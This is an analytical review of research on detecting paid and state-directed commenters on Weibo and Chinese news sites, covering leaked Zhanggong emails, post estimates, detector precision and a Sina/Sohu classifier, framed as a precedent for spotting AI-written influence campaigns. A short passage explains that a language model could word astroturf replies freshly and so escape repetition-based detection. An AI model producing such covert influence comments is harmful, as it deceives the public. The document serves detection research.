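# Detecting paid commenters on Weibo as a precedent for detecting AI-written influence campaigns

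## Who posts for hire on Weibo, and how is detection measured?

Weibo is a Chinese social network, often compared with Twitter, where people publish short public posts and comment on each other's. According to 凤凰网's *微博发布2026年Q3财报* (2026), a news report on the company's third-quarter results, 551 million people used it in September 2026, and 254 million on an average day.

Some people comment on Weibo because a client, an employer or a government office has told them to. Astroturfing is organised posting that poses as the spontaneous opinion of ordinary people. Since about 2011, researchers have tried to detect it on Chinese platforms using account behaviour, repeated wording and the emotional tone of comments. Their results are relevant again because AI can now write the comments for influence operations, which are organised efforts to shift public opinion while hiding who is behind them.

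### Why hired posters work in the comments

*Penny for Your Thoughts* (Yang, Yang and Wilson, 2015), an early search for government commenters, describes Weibo as it worked in the years that much of the detection research covers. A post could hold 140 characters and could include a hashtag, mention another user or repost someone else's post. Each post had a comment thread, which Twitter lacked at the time. Comments outnumbered posts by about ten to one and were most concentrated on celebrities' posts. Yang and colleagues concluded that anyone who wants a large audience for propaganda should comment on those posts.

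A new account that posts on its own page has no readers, but one that comments under a film star's post reaches the star's readers. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, likewise note that a Weibo user with few followers can still be highly influential by commenting on more popular accounts. An organiser therefore doesn't need to build an audience and can treat accounts as disposable. This makes detection harder, because a disposable account leaves behind only a username, a few timestamps and perhaps two lines of text.

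### State commenters, the water army and volunteer supporters

Chinese internet users often throw one insult at people who differ a good deal in who directs them and why they write.

A state commenter posts at the direction of a Chinese government body while appearing to be an ordinary user. The official title is Internet commentator, but these commenters are popularly known as the "50 cent party", or *wumao*, after the half yuan each post supposedly earns. *Manufacturing Consent in Cyberspace* (Han, 2015), which draws on leaked instructions, official media and several years of watching Chinese forums, reconstructs a case from Hengyang, a city in Hunan province. In 2008 officials there wanted public discussion of a local slogan, "Liberate Thinking and Develop Hengyang", and picked a single thread on a local forum to host it. A notice of 26 September called for 1,000 replies and gave quotas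 to the counties, districts and bureaus under the city. A second notice, titled "Urgent Task", asked each commentator for at least 60 opinions before 15 October. Replies were to run from 100 to 500 words, avoid empty talk and appear under several pseudonyms.

The commentators produced 1,115 replies, all but 25 of them between 22 September and 2 November. No replies came for the next eight days. Then 23 came within an hour on the evening of 11 November, and two more came after that. Han found little evidence that any member of the public had joined in.

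The popular belief that these commenters earn half a yuan a post is mistaken, although it has a real origin. Han traces the nickname to Changsha, the capital of Hunan, where the city's Party committee began paying commentators 600 yuan a month plus 50 cents (half a yuan) a post in October 2004. Elsewhere, Han found rates as low as 10 cents and a Hengyang website that capped the payments at 100 yuan a month. King and colleagues examined emails leaked from one district's propaganda office and found no evidence of piece rates or any other extra pay. Almost all the people posting were government employees, and King and colleagues guess that posting was part of their job or counted in performance reviews.

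These findings cover different places and years, and neither shows how commenters were paid nationally. Some places certainly paid by the post, but there is little evidence that state commenters in general were people in internet cafés earning half a yuan per post. "State-paid" is still accurate in that the typical author in the leaked emails drew a government salary and wrote the posts for a government office. Han likewise describes many commentators as public servants who were assigned the task on top of their routine work. The form of pay may well affect what can be detected, because people paid by the post have a reason to post as much and as fast as possible, whereas salaried officials have a reason to finish the assignment and stop.

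The water army consists of commercial posters who work for companies, celebrities or anyone else who pays. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2011), one of whom took such a job, describe the posters in *Battling the Internet Water Army* as mainly college students and unemployed people. Public relations firms hired them for a "mission", a separate team supplied user IDs and templates, and staff checked each post before the poster received 30 or 50 cents for it. The popular story of payment per post thus fits this commercial trade better than it fits the officials in the leaked emails.

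Chen and colleagues' first example is a thread posted on 16 July 2009 in the *World of Warcraft* forum of Baidu, the Chinese search company. It had the title "Junpeng Jia, your mother asked you to go back home for dinner!" and no content. In two days it drew 300,621 replies and more than 7 million clicks. Several days later a PR company in Beijing announced that it had designed the whole event to keep the game popular while the game's servers were down for maintenance. The company said it had employed more than 800 posters, who used nearly 20,000 user IDs.

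China Digital Times, a website that collects and translates material from the Chinese internet, carried a *People's Daily* report of 300,000 comments by the morning of 18 July and 315,649 on 20 July, when the thread reached the forum's limit. The thread's size is not disputed, but it is less clear how much of it the company bought. The company's figures imply about 25 IDs per poster and, if its staff wrote every reply, about 375 replies each in two days, which is possible. But the firm sells online attention, so it had reason to claim a famous success, and players who could not get into their game had their own reasons to join in a joke. Chen and colleagues say that the campaign drew in normal users. The thread is probably a mixture of paid and unpaid comments in unknown proportions, so it illustrates the water army well but is a poor test for a detector.

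Some people defend the government online without pay, out of conviction. Chinese slang calls them *ziganwu*, short for a phrase about a fifty-center who brings their own provisions. According to China Digital Times' *Words of the Week* (2015), they use the label for themselves and say their pro-government opinions are their own. In *Defending the Authoritarian Regime Online*, Han (2015) followed a community that had adopted the label and argued with critics of the government. Zhou Xiaoping, a blogger well known for nationalist and anti-Western views, is probably one of these volunteers. Other users accused Zhou of belonging to the 50 cent party, but King and colleagues, who traced a handful of accused people across several platforms, thought it highly unlikely. Others accused of it included a former chief economist of the World Bank, a comedian and even a blogger known for criticising the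 government.

The categories are less distinct than their definitions suggest. China Digital Times notes that the Communist Youth League runs a campaign in which unpaid volunteers spread "positive energy" online, so pay cannot determine how to classify someone who joins it. The better test is whether a government body told the person to post, but a reader who sees only the comment cannot tell.

Detection research has covered these groups unevenly. The main Weibo detector based on emotional tone was trained on commercial trolls active around celebrities and companies, while the best evidence on state commenters comes from the leaked emails. Results for the water army are therefore at most hypotheses about state commenters.

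### How researchers measure a detector

Most detectors are classifiers, programs that sort items into categories such as "paid" and "not paid". A classifier typically learns from labelled examples. Researchers collect accounts or comments whose category they believe they know and describe each one with numbers, such as replies per day or how often a certain word occurs. The program gives each number a weight, predicts the category, and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors against the labels. Researchers then test it on labelled examples it was not trained on, because a program can do very well on its training examples merely by memorising them.

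Measuring detection requires ground truth, or reliable knowledge of which accounts are paid or directed, and this is scarce. Chen and colleagues wrote that nobody can make an absolute claim unless a poster admits to the work or the employer discloses it, and they expected neither. Yang and colleagues had no ground truth for state commenters either. The leaked emails are a rare disclosure of the kind Chen and colleagues described. Without one, researchers usually read through accounts and label those that look hired. A classifier trained on such labels learns to reproduce the reader's judgement, so a high score means that it agrees with the reader, even where the reader was wrong. These errors are a serious worry given who ends up accused of being *wumao*.

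Suppose that the labels are sound. The following counts are invented. Of 10,000 comments, 100 are paid, and a detector examines them all.

| | Flagged as paid | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid comments | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sincere comments | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, which is 80 plus 9,405 out of 10,000, or about 95 per cent. Recall is the share of paid comments that the detector flags, which is 80 out of 100, or 80 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are paid, which is only 80 out of 575, or 14 per cent, so about six of every seven flagged comments are sincere.

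The cause is the base rate, the share of all items that belong to the group the detector is meant to find, which is 1 per cent in the table. When the base rate is this low, accuracy is almost no guide to how well a detector works. A program that never flagged anything would score 99 per cent on the same comments without catching anyone. King and colleagues give an example from political science, where a useless forecast that no pair of countries was at war in any year since the Second World War is about 99.9 per cent accurate.

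Precision changes with the base rate even when the detector stays the same. Give the same program a balanced test of 100 paid and 100 sincere comments, and it will flag 80 of the paid ones and 5 of the sincere ones. Precision is now 94 per cent. In general, if *r* is recall, *f* the share of sincere comments that the detector wrongly flags and *b* the base rate, then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

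As *b* shrinks, the false alarms in the second half of the denominator swamp the correct ones.

The overall base rate for state commenters is probably lower than the one in the table. The 2013 figures from King and colleagues suggest that state commenters wrote roughly 1 in 380 posts on Chinese commercial sites. They report about 1 in 178, but that ratio compares all of their estimated 448 million state posts a year with 80 billion posts on commercial sites, and they place only 212 million of the state posts on those sites. The invented detector would have a precision of about 8 per cent at 1 in 178 and 4 per cent at 1 in 380. The share can be much higher within a single thread, as in Hengyang, where nearly every reply was written to order. A precision figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the mix of posts it was measured on.

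### The posters and the campaign

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or word fragment, and it writes by predicting one after another. Someone who tells a current model what to argue, in whose voice and at what length can quickly get thousands of differently worded comments.

If the Hengyang officials had used a language model in 2008, it could have worded the sixtieth reply as freshly as the first. Han found most of the actual replies highly similar in format and official phrasing, and attributes the clumsiness of state commenters partly to low motivation, since people with a quota and little interest in the task repeat themselves. The replies also came in waves, because officials chose one thread, set one deadline and wanted a thousand replies. Those waves could still have appeared with a model unless the officials had also spread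 out the posting. The stiff language is harder to attribute to human writers alone, because Han also blames rigid instructions, and an office could give the same instructions to a model.

Each detection method since 2011 raises the question of which of its clues came from the labour of human posters and which came from the campaign itself.

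## What do leaked records show about state commenters?

The leaked emails all come from one mailbox, which belonged to the Internet Propaganda Office in Zhanggong, a district of about 468,000 people in Ganzhou, in the southern province of Jiangxi. A blogger known as Xiaolan published them in December 2014. According to Quartz's *Hacked emails reveal China’s elaborate and absurd internet propaganda machine*, Xiaolan guessed the password, which was the department's initials followed by 123456.

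### The Zhanggong archive

The propaganda office handed out commenting tasks, and the commenters emailed back copies of their posts to claim credit. *Thousands of Local Internet Propaganda Emails Leaked*, from China Digital Times, describes a directory listing three full-time staff and more than 300 commentators, whose job titles show they were cadres and officials. King and colleagues worked through 2,341 emails from February 2013 to November 2014 and extracted 43,757 posts. More than 200 government agencies wrote 99.3 per cent of them. The propaganda office contributed 9,159 and the district's commerce bureau 2,343. Others came from the tax and sports bureaus, the district court and village offices.

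King and colleagues checked names, phone numbers, accounts and posts in the leaked emails against outside sources, and all of them matched. They also looked for signs of automated posting and concluded that a specific person had written each post.

Only part of the archive is evidence about Weibo. About 30 per cent of the posts had no recorded location. Of the rest, 53 per cent were comments on government websites and 47 per cent were on commercial sites, where Weibo had the largest share. By these figures, roughly a quarter of the posts with a known location, or about 7,700, were on Weibo.

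No earlier study had ground truth of this kind, including Yang and colleagues' search of 26 million Weibo posts and comments. But the emails confirm only that an office reported a post as completed work, not that its author hid the connection. Wei's master's thesis, *Deep Learning-Based Detection of Government Astroturfers in Chinese Social Media* (2019), reuses the archive. Wei found many questions and answers about community life in it, as well as tributes to revolutionary martyrs that ended with the name of a district committee in brackets, or with a pupil's name, school and class. Tributes signed this way don't hide who wrote them, so they are not astroturfing. It is unclear how many there are, but they are probably concentrated around the commemorations that fill much of the archive.

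### Bursts and assignments

The commenters did not post at a steady rate. King and colleagues plotted the posts by day and labelled eight large bursts.

| Date | Occasion | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| April 2013 | Qingming, the tomb-sweeping festival | more than 18,000 |
| May 2013 | President Xi Jinping's "China Dream" slogan | more than 1,800 |
| July 2013 | Riots in Shanshan, in the Xinjiang region | 1,100 |
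| November 2013 | A plenary session of the Party's Central Committee | more than 3,400 |
| February 2014 | Ganzhou's annual political meetings | more than 1,200 |
| May 2014 | An explosion at a railway station in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital | 3,500 |
| July–August 2014 | Anniversary of a central subsidy for the region | more than 2,600 |
| October 2014 | Martyrs' Day | 3,500 |

Together the bursts hold at least 35,100 posts, about four-fifths of the archive. Qingming in 2013 accounts for 41 per cent by itself.

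King and colleagues infer that the government floods the internet with cheerful, irrelevant posts to distract people when it fears protest. Their best example is the office's response to the Shanshan riots. At 5.30 p.m. the office circulated three popular posts about Xinjiang and described the events as terrorism. By 8 p.m., apparently after a decision to change the subject, it was reporting to the city that it had created hundreds of posts on topics such as the China Dream and local economic development.

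The other bursts fit the theory less well. Only two of the eight followed violence, and they contain about 4,600 posts, roughly a tenth of the archive. The rest fall on festivals, anniversaries and political meetings, when a propaganda office would be busy even if protest were unlikely. King and colleagues answer that such dates are themselves dangerous, since Qingming has been a focal point for protest and provincial notices ask local governments to be vigilant then. That is plausible, but posts about martyrs during a festival for the dead do not change the subject. King and colleagues also concede that the emails do not show whether the instructions began in Zhanggong or higher up, and that they cannot establish the cause of every burst.

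Quartz traced one assignment from the order to the resulting posts, and here the motive looks more like flattery. On 16 January 2014 Ganzhou's Party secretary, Shi Wenqing, answered questions from the public on a local news site's forum. The propaganda office told each commentator to post at least once and supplied seven talking points. Four of the seven appeared in the forum word for word. One, about how orderly the city's taxis had become, appeared three times, and another appeared 17 times.

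Three days later, the office ordered each unit to repost approving comments at least 200 times by 5 p.m. on 21 January. One Weibo account made 70 reposts within half an hour. An email dated 5 March listed that account among 113 that the office would stop using for reposts. The next day, the account began posting about a local play and ways to clean a kitchen.

These are the habits of people with a quota, as in Hengyang, and they leave traces that a detector could use. But this evidence comes from one event in one district, and the same archive contains more careful work. Quartz found a post that declared love for Ganzhou and then slipped in praise for a disputed development project.

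### What the commenters wrote about

King and colleagues set aside adverts, jokes and purely personal posts, then sorted the rest into five categories. *Taunting* means insulting foreign countries or mocking pro-Western and pro-democracy views. *Argument* takes a side on a disputed question, often in reply to someone. *Non-argumentative praise or suggestions* praises something specific, such as a housing programme, without replying to anyone. *Factual reporting* describes what the government is doing. *Cheerleading* covers general patriotism, inspiring slogans and gratitude to heroes, and "I love China" is a typical example. Two coders categorised the same 200 posts and agreed on 93 per cent.

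They first used it to examine the popular image of a state commenter. Among 9,911 posts from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned the 50 cent party, they found 128 by people accused of belonging to it. Of these, 65 per cent taunted or argued, and only 5 per cent were cheerleading.

Coders found no taunting or argument in a random sample of 200 leaked posts. If 5 per cent of the archive had been taunting or argument, the chance of drawing none would have been 0.95 to the power of 200, or about 1 in 28,500. A true share of 1 per cent would produce no such posts in the sample about 13 per cent of the time, so the archive could easily contain a few, and a longer search did find some. Sampling error therefore can't explain this result if, as was believed, these commenters mainly argued.

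King and colleagues estimated each category's share of the whole archive with ReadMe, a program that estimates proportions without classifying individual posts. Hand-coded posts show which words each category tends to use, and the program combines this with the mixture of words in the whole archive to estimate how common each category is. About 80 per cent of the leaked posts were cheerleading and 14 per cent were non-argumentative praise or suggestions. ReadMe is suited to studying strategy, but it cannot identify individual suspicious comments.

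Commenters might have reported only their blandest work to the office, so King and colleagues collected everything posted by the 498 Weibo accounts named in the emails, a total of 167,977 posts. Cheerleading fell to 51 per cent, factual reporting rose to 20 per cent and argument reached only 6 per cent. Many of the accounts belonged to real government employees who also posted about their children, pop stars and their own opinions, so an argumentative post might have been an assignment or the employee's private view.

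### Finding accounts without reading their posts

To learn whether Zhanggong was typical, King and colleagues needed to find state commenters in places with no leak. They looked for account signals rather than cheerleading, because a search for cheerleading would have found cheerleaders regardless of what state commenters actually do.

King and colleagues divided the 498 known accounts into *ordinary* accounts, which a real person also used for everyday purposes, and *exclusive* accounts, which were pseudonymous and carried almost nothing except assigned posts and adverts. They classed an account as exclusive if it had commented on or forwarded a post by the district government's Weibo account and had ten or fewer followers. 202 accounts met both conditions. Taunting and argument together made up 5 per cent of the exclusive accounts' posts, against 11 per cent for the ordinary accounts, and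 cheerleading was the largest category in both. They concluded that they could study exclusive accounts alone without much distortion.

When the researchers applied the rules to all of Weibo, they found 1,031 matching accounts that had engaged with the Zhanggong government, 829 of which did not appear in the leaked emails. Of China's 2,862 counties, 1,338 had a propaganda department with a public website, as Zhanggong did, and the researchers then randomly selected 100 of these. For each county, they collected up to 200 posts from the government's account, identified everyone who had commented on or forwarded them, and kept those with ten or fewer followers.

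| Posts examined by King and colleagues | Taunting | Argument | Praise or suggestions | Factual reporting | Cheerleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By people accused online | 29 | 36 | 22 | 8 | 5 |
| In the leaked emails | near 0 | near 0 | 14 | small | 80 |
| From all 498 leaked Weibo accounts | near 0 | 6 | 23 | 20 | 51 |
| From two-rule accounts, Zhanggong | 4 | near 0 | 22 | 16 | 57 |
| From two-rule accounts, 100 counties | 4 | 4 | 9 | 18 | 64 |

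The similarity of the last three rows is weaker evidence than it looks. The rules separated one kind of known state commenter from another, but the leak contains no ordinary citizens, so it can't show whether the rules separate state commenters from the public. A resident who opens a Weibo account to thank the county for mending a road, and never has more than ten followers, would meet both conditions. So would a civil servant who comments unprompted. Both would probably write something positive, which would be counted as confirming the cheerleading pattern.

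The rules found 202 of the 498 known Weibo accounts, a recall of 41 per cent. Their precision in Zhanggong was at least 20 per cent, because 202 of the 1,031 accounts they identified appear in the leak. The archive does not show how many of the other 829 belonged to state commenters, so the true precision could be anywhere from 20 to 100 per cent.

King and colleagues therefore posed as ordinary users and sent the account holders private messages on Weibo. Each message praised a comment as inspiring, then politely asked, in the government's own terms for the work, "do you have any public opinion guidance management, or online commenting experience?" (in English translation). They put the same question to a sample of known commenters from the leak and to a random sample of presumed non-commenters, who were Weibo users with more than ten followers who did not engage with government accounts.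 Among those who replied, 59 per cent of the accounts that the rules had picked out said yes, compared with 57 per cent of the known commenters and 19 per cent of the presumed non-commenters.

If a share *s* of the suspected accounts were state commenters, and these and the remaining accounts answered as their comparison samples did, the expected proportion of yes answers would be 19 + 38*s* per cent. The observed 59 per cent gives an *s* slightly above 1, which implies that practically all of the suspected accounts were state commenters. This is the strongest support for the two rules, and few detection studies attempt a similar test.

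King and colleagues suggest that all the suspected accounts were state commenters because 59 and 57 per cent do not differ significantly, but the survey doesn't establish this. They withheld the sample sizes to protect the people involved, so nobody can tell whether the survey rules out a true rate of, for example, 50 per cent, which would imply that about four-fifths of the suspects were state commenters. Only 6.5 per cent of those who received the message answered, though King and colleagues found few measurable differences between those who replied and those who didn't. The comparison group is also a poor match, since it differs from the suspects on both of the rules under test. People who comment on a county government's page may be more willing than the average user to claim "online commenting experience". The fairest control would be users with few followers who engage with government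 accounts and are known not to work for them, but no such list exists.

King and colleagues also cite the dates when accounts were created as support. Accounts that the rules identified were created at an average rate of 19 a month, but 41 appeared in the month after a late February 2014 meeting at which Xi Jinping called for better guidance of online opinion, and 174 in the month after that. In Zhanggong, new accounts rose from the usual 7.7 a month to 156 in February, then fell to 39 in March. The national jump is hard to explain as ordinary citizens praising their local roads. The February jump in Zhanggong is more puzzling, because the meeting left little of the month for anyone to respond. The district had just run its January reposting campaign and was about to drop 113 accounts, so it may have been replacing them.

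The other supporting evidence is an editorial in the *Global Times*, a newspaper published by the Party's *People's Daily*. According to King and colleagues, it appeared on 21 May 2016, after a draft of their study had reached the press, and was mainly meant to defend the government's practices. They treat its failure to dispute their results as tacit agreement. That is a generous reading of an editorial, and the writer implied that the researchers had confused official commenters with unauthorised groups.

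### How one district became 448 million posts

The study's best-known and least certain result is its estimate that the Chinese government fabricates 448 million posts a year. King and colleagues gave 488 million in the abstract of a May 2016 draft, but that draft's own calculation comes to 448 million, so the higher number was evidently a mistake. The published calculation has four steps.

1. In the 365 days from 11 February 2013, commenters reported 30,215 posts to the Zhanggong office.
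2. The two rules found 1,031 exclusive accounts in the district, but only 202 were in the emails. Assuming that the emails miss other posts in the same proportion, the total is 30,215 × 1,031 / 202, or 154,216.
3. Zhanggong had about 290,000 internet users, so this is 0.531 posts per user. At the same rate, the users of Jiangxi province would account for 10.65 million posts.
4. Dividing 10.65 million by Jiangxi's internet users and multiplying by China's 617.58 million users gives 448 million.

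The last two steps use different numbers of internet users for Jiangxi, about 20 million in step 3 and 14.68 million in step 4. If both steps use the same number, it cancels out, so the rate stays at 0.531 and the national total becomes about 328 million.

Step 2 matters more because it multiplies everything by 5.1, assuming that all 829 additional accounts belonged to state commenters. Even if they did, exclusive Weibo accounts made only 689 of the 43,757 posts in the archive, or 1.6 per cent. The rest came from ordinary Weibo accounts or other sites, and there is no evidence that those posts are missing from the emails at the same rate. The table below recalculates the total with a consistent count of users, under different assumptions about the 829 accounts. The last column keeps King and colleagues' assumption that 47 per cent of the posts were on commercial sites, which carried about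 80 billion posts a year.

| Assumption | State posts a year | State share of commercial posts |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 448 million | 1 in 380 |
| All 829 accounts are state commenters | 328 million | 1 in 520 |
| Half of them are | 196 million | 1 in 870 |
| None of them are | 64 million | 1 in 2,600 |

The table leaves out the published ratio of 1 in 178 because of the mismatch explained earlier.

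The estimate also depends on the choice of year. Qingming in 2013 supplied about 60 per cent of that year's 30,215 posts. In the archive's other nine and a half months the office received 13,542, an annual rate of about 17,000, and starting from that figure would cut every row by more than 40 per cent. The estimate could also be too low, because the archive covers a single propaganda office and other state bodies may direct commenters of their own. Zhanggong was once part of a revolutionary base that Mao Zedong helped to establish, and may produce more or fewer posts than is typical. King and colleagues give no margin of error and invite readers to change the assumptions. The calculation can support little more than a range from tens to hundreds of millions of posts a year. The base rate for a detector on commercial sites is therefore low and uncertain by a factor of several.

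### Miller's evidence from news sites

In *Automated detection of Chinese Government astroturfers using network and social metadata*, Miller (2016) used a much larger set of comments, 70 million on 6 million articles at 19 popular Chinese news websites. Miller estimated that government astroturfers had written about 15 per cent of them, a much higher share.

Miller used metadata, the information stored alongside a comment, to find patterns that match the way state commenters work, without labelling the comments by hand. According to Wei, several users post from one IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), that address produces a very large volume of comments, the comments are full sentences, and Weibo accounts linked to the address follow official government accounts or are followed by them. Each pattern fits an office whose staff share a connection and have an assignment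 to finish. A water army firm might also produce the first three, so the ties to official accounts are probably the main evidence that separates state commenters from commercial ones.

Miller then trained models on these labels and tested them on the leaked Zhanggong posts, where they reached an accuracy of up to 94.1 per cent. The test is independent, since the labels came from elsewhere. But the leaked posts are all supposed to be written by state commenters, so this accuracy measures recall, not how many sincere comments the models would wrongly flag.

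Wei also reports an F1 score of 0.68 for Miller's method. F1 combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), and is high only when both are high. If the 0.68 and the 94.1 per cent come from the same test, then that test also included sincere comments, and the models made nearly as many mistakes as correct identifications of state comments. The high accuracy would come mostly from classifying sincere comments correctly, which is easy.

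False alarms also matter for the 15 per cent estimate. Suppose a detector catches 94 per cent of state comments and wrongly flags 6 per cent of the others. If the true share of state comments is 10 per cent, the detector flags 9.4 + 5.4 = 14.8 per cent of all comments. Counting flagged comments would then overstate the true share by about half.

Wei's detector illustrates why labels based on commenters' behaviour may still be better than labels based on reading their comments. Twelve people labelled comments as the work of state commenters if they praised or defended the Party, its leaders or its policies. The readers agreed closely with one another, and a neural network trained on their labels scored about 96 per cent on comments from the same collection, but its accuracy fell to between 66 and 87 per cent on the leaked posts. The readers had labelled support for the government, which volunteers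 also express. Miller's approach avoids that confusion in principle, but Wei points out that it needs IP addresses, which most platforms no longer reveal and commenters can disguise.

Miller's 15 per cent is consistent with the far lower shares from Zhanggong. Fifteen per cent of 70 million is about 10 million comments, which is small compared with any of the national totals above. A propaganda office would want its comments to appear on news articles, and King and colleagues themselves thought that state commenters wrote a large proportion of comments on government websites. On commercial social media, state comments make up a smaller share because they are mixed in with tens of billions of posts on all subjects.

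### Why the accounts of content disagree

Researchers disagree mainly about what state commenters write. In *Can the Chinese government really control the Internet?*, Gallagher and Miller (2017) used metadata from more than 50 million posts on news sites to estimate the state's share at "at least one in every six", slightly above Miller's earlier figure. They describe official manuals that tell commentators to "hog the seats on the Internet sofa", which means filling the top of a comment section before critics arrive. When Xi Jinping misread a speech at the G20 summit in September 2016, commenters rushed to post support for him under articles about the summit, while censors removed references to the mistake.

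In July 2016 a tribunal in The Hague ruled for the Philippines in its case against China over the South China Sea. Only 36 per cent of the comments that Gallagher and Miller attributed to state commenters were cheerleading. More than half argued for war, used racial slurs about Filipinos, insulted other users or raged at the ruling. Weibo's censors were deleting very similar messages at the time.

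After explosions at a warehouse in the port of Tianjin killed 173 people in August 2015, ordinary commenters were angry and blamed lax enforcement. The comments attributed to the state focused on sadness, pride and unity, praised the firefighters and urged people to trust the government. A program that scored emotional tone would have rated the state-attributed comments as sad here and angry in the other case.

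Different methods could explain some of this. King and colleagues counted posts that offices had reported as their own work, whereas Gallagher and Miller inferred authorship. The comments on the Hague ruling resemble the posts of people accused of being state commenters, most of whom were probably volunteers or just patriotic. If a shared connection at a university or a state company can trigger the labels, a nationalist uproar would bring many such people into the count. This is the most serious doubt about the Hague figures. But the labels clearly pick up something other than general opinion, because the labeled comments after Tianjin differed sharply from everyone else's.

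The site also affects what commenters write. Zhanggong's commenters put about half of their located posts on government websites. A thread of tributes there encourages more tributes, while a news article about a lost court case encourages reactions to the case. In the study by King and colleagues, cheerleading made up 80 per cent of all leaked posts but 51 per cent of posts from the leaked Weibo accounts, although the employees' private posts may account for some of the difference.

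The event probably explains the difference in content better than the method or the site does, because Gallagher and Miller used the same method on the same kind of site for both the Hague ruling and the Tianjin explosions, and the content changed completely. None of Zhanggong's eight bursts concerned a dispute with a foreign country, so the archive can't show how its commenters would have reacted to one. The Tianjin case doesn't fit distraction well, since the commenters stayed on the subject of the explosions and tried to change how people felt about them. Gallagher and Miller attribute the inconsistency to a fragmented state, in which agencies and regions pursue different aims. That would also explain why commenters and censors worked against each other over the Hague ruling, but so would volunteers being mislabelled as state commenters.

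The finding that state commenters rarely argue therefore holds for Zhanggong in 2013 and 2014, and fairly well for accounts like Zhanggong's in other counties, but not for every body that directs commenters. King and colleagues mention the public security system and the Communist Youth League, the Party's youth organisation, as possible exceptions. In May 2015 Xiaolan published emails from the League's Shanghai branch, and Global Voices' *Leaked Emails Reveal Details of China's Online ‘Youth Civilization Volunteers’* (2015) describes the League's recruitment of college students as unpaid commentators who would "purify" the internet. The national target was more than 10 million volunteers. Students are likely to post from their own phones and from accounts that their friends follow, so the two rules and Miller's search for busy office connections could both miss most of them.

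## Can activity and repeated wording expose paid posters?

Researchers without leaked emails have to look for paid posters in public data, such as how often an account comments, whom it replies to and whether it repeats itself. Most early detection methods are based on the assumption that paid posters want to finish the job, so they post fast, ignore the conversation and reuse their own sentences. This assumption comes from commercial paid posting, and its best-known test concerns the "water army" of paid commenters.

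### Learning the trade from the inside

For the study by Chen and colleagues, Cheng Chen took a posting job from a recruiting website that listed missions with instructions. A poster normally had three hours to finish, had to spread articles over different forums and was not supposed to copy other people's replies. An assignment failed if a website's administrators deleted the posts. Because pay depended on the number of posts, the researchers expected posters to take shortcuts that would show up in statistics.

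The researchers looked for paid posters in comments about a 2010 feud between two Chinese software companies, Qihu 360 and Tencent. In September, Qihu 360 accused Tencent's messaging program, QQ, of secretly scanning users' hard disks, and Tencent then refused to serve anyone who had Qihu 360's software installed. Both companies denied hiring posters. The researchers collected the comments under 22 news reports on Sina.com and 24 on Sohu.com. Neither set comes from Weibo, which Sina also launched.

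The researchers then discarded anonymous comments, comments from mobile phones (which all appeared under one shared name) and users with fewer than four comments. This left 20,738 of Sina's 53,723 comments but only 1,220 of Sohu's 115,491, or about 1 per cent. The four-comment minimum may have removed many of the paid posters, since the researchers' evidence of paid posting was that many negative comments came from newly registered IDs that hardly posted again.

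The researchers labelled the Sina users by reading their comments. They picked out 70 "potential paid posters", largely because these users' comments were meaningless or contradicted each other. The tables compare them with 452 normal users, which makes 522 in all, but the text gives the total as 552.

### Four habits and a wording test

Chen and colleagues measured four habits for each user: the share of comments that were replies, the average time between comments, the number of active days and the number of news reports commented on. They excluded breaks of more than 24 hours from the average.

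| Habit on Sina | 70 suspected posters | 452 other users |
|---|---|---|
| At most half of comments were replies | 84% | 27% |
| Average gap under 2.5 minutes | 50% | 23% |
| Active on more than four days | 0% | 4% |
| Commented on only one report | 44% | 44% |

The suspects replied less, posted faster and abandoned their accounts a little sooner than other users, but the number of news reports did not distinguish the two groups. Even the reply share, the clearest of the four signals, is weak on its own. A rule that flagged everyone who mostly wrote new comments would catch 59 of the 70 suspects but also 121 other users, for a precision of 33 per cent.

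The wording test looks for near-duplicate text, or posts that share most of their words after small edits. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so a program first splits each comment into words and drops the purely grammatical ones, leaving the content words. It then takes two comments by the same user and divides the number of content words they share by the number in the shorter one. The comments count as similar if the result is above 80 per cent. If the shorter comment has six content words, for example, at least five must appear in the other.

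The researchers set the threshold at three or more similar pairs of comments because impatient people on slow connections sometimes pressed the submit button twice. On Sina, 61 of the 70 suspects had at least three such pairs, compared with 46 of the 452 other users. This rule alone would have a precision of 57 per cent, much higher than that of the reply share.

The test divides by the length of the shorter comment, so a two-word slogan matches any longer comment that contains both words. A sincere fan who keeps writing "support 360" therefore looks like someone copying text. The number of pairs also grows much faster than the number of comments, so three similar pairs are much easier to reach on Sina than on Sohu. The average Sina user in the data wrote about 38 comments, which make 703 pairs, while the average Sohu user wrote between five and six, which make 10 to 15.

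### What the second site showed

Chen and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two groups of examples, on the Sina users. They then tested it on Sohu users, whom they had also labelled by reading their comments, 82 as suspected paid posters and 141 as normal. This is a harder test than holding back some of the Sina users, and it shows whether the clues carry over to another site.

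For comparison, the first row of the table gives the score of a program that labels everyone normal. The paper does not make this comparison.

| Test on Sohu | Suspects caught (of 82) | Others flagged (of 141) | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call everyone normal | 0 | 0 | 63.2% | none | 0% |
| Reply share and posting interval | 2 | 0 | 64.1% | 100% | 2.4% |
| All four habits | 32 | 33 | 62.8% | 49.2% | 39.0% |
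| Four habits and the wording test | 60 | 3 | 88.8% | 95.2% | 73.2% |

Using the two habits that had best separated suspected paid posters from normal users on Sina, the classifier found two suspects on Sohu. With all four habits, it flagged 65 users and caught 32 suspects, compared with about 24 if it had flagged 65 users at random. Its overall accuracy was still slightly lower than if it had labeled everyone normal. Adding the wording test increased the number of users classified correctly by 58. Nearly all the classifier's ability to identify suspects therefore came from repeated wording, which a poster can avoid by paraphrasing.

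The habits probably failed on Sohu partly because its users left so few comments. An average interval or reply share calculated from five comments is mostly noise, and a boundary learned from heavy commenters may be wrong for light ones.

The comparison also gives the wording test an advantage. The researchers chose the suspects by reading their comments, and repetition is easy to notice when reading one user's comments in sequence. Repetition therefore probably influenced the labels, whereas posting intervals can't be seen by reading the comments. Part of the 88.8 per cent may reflect the program detecting repetition that the researchers had already noticed.

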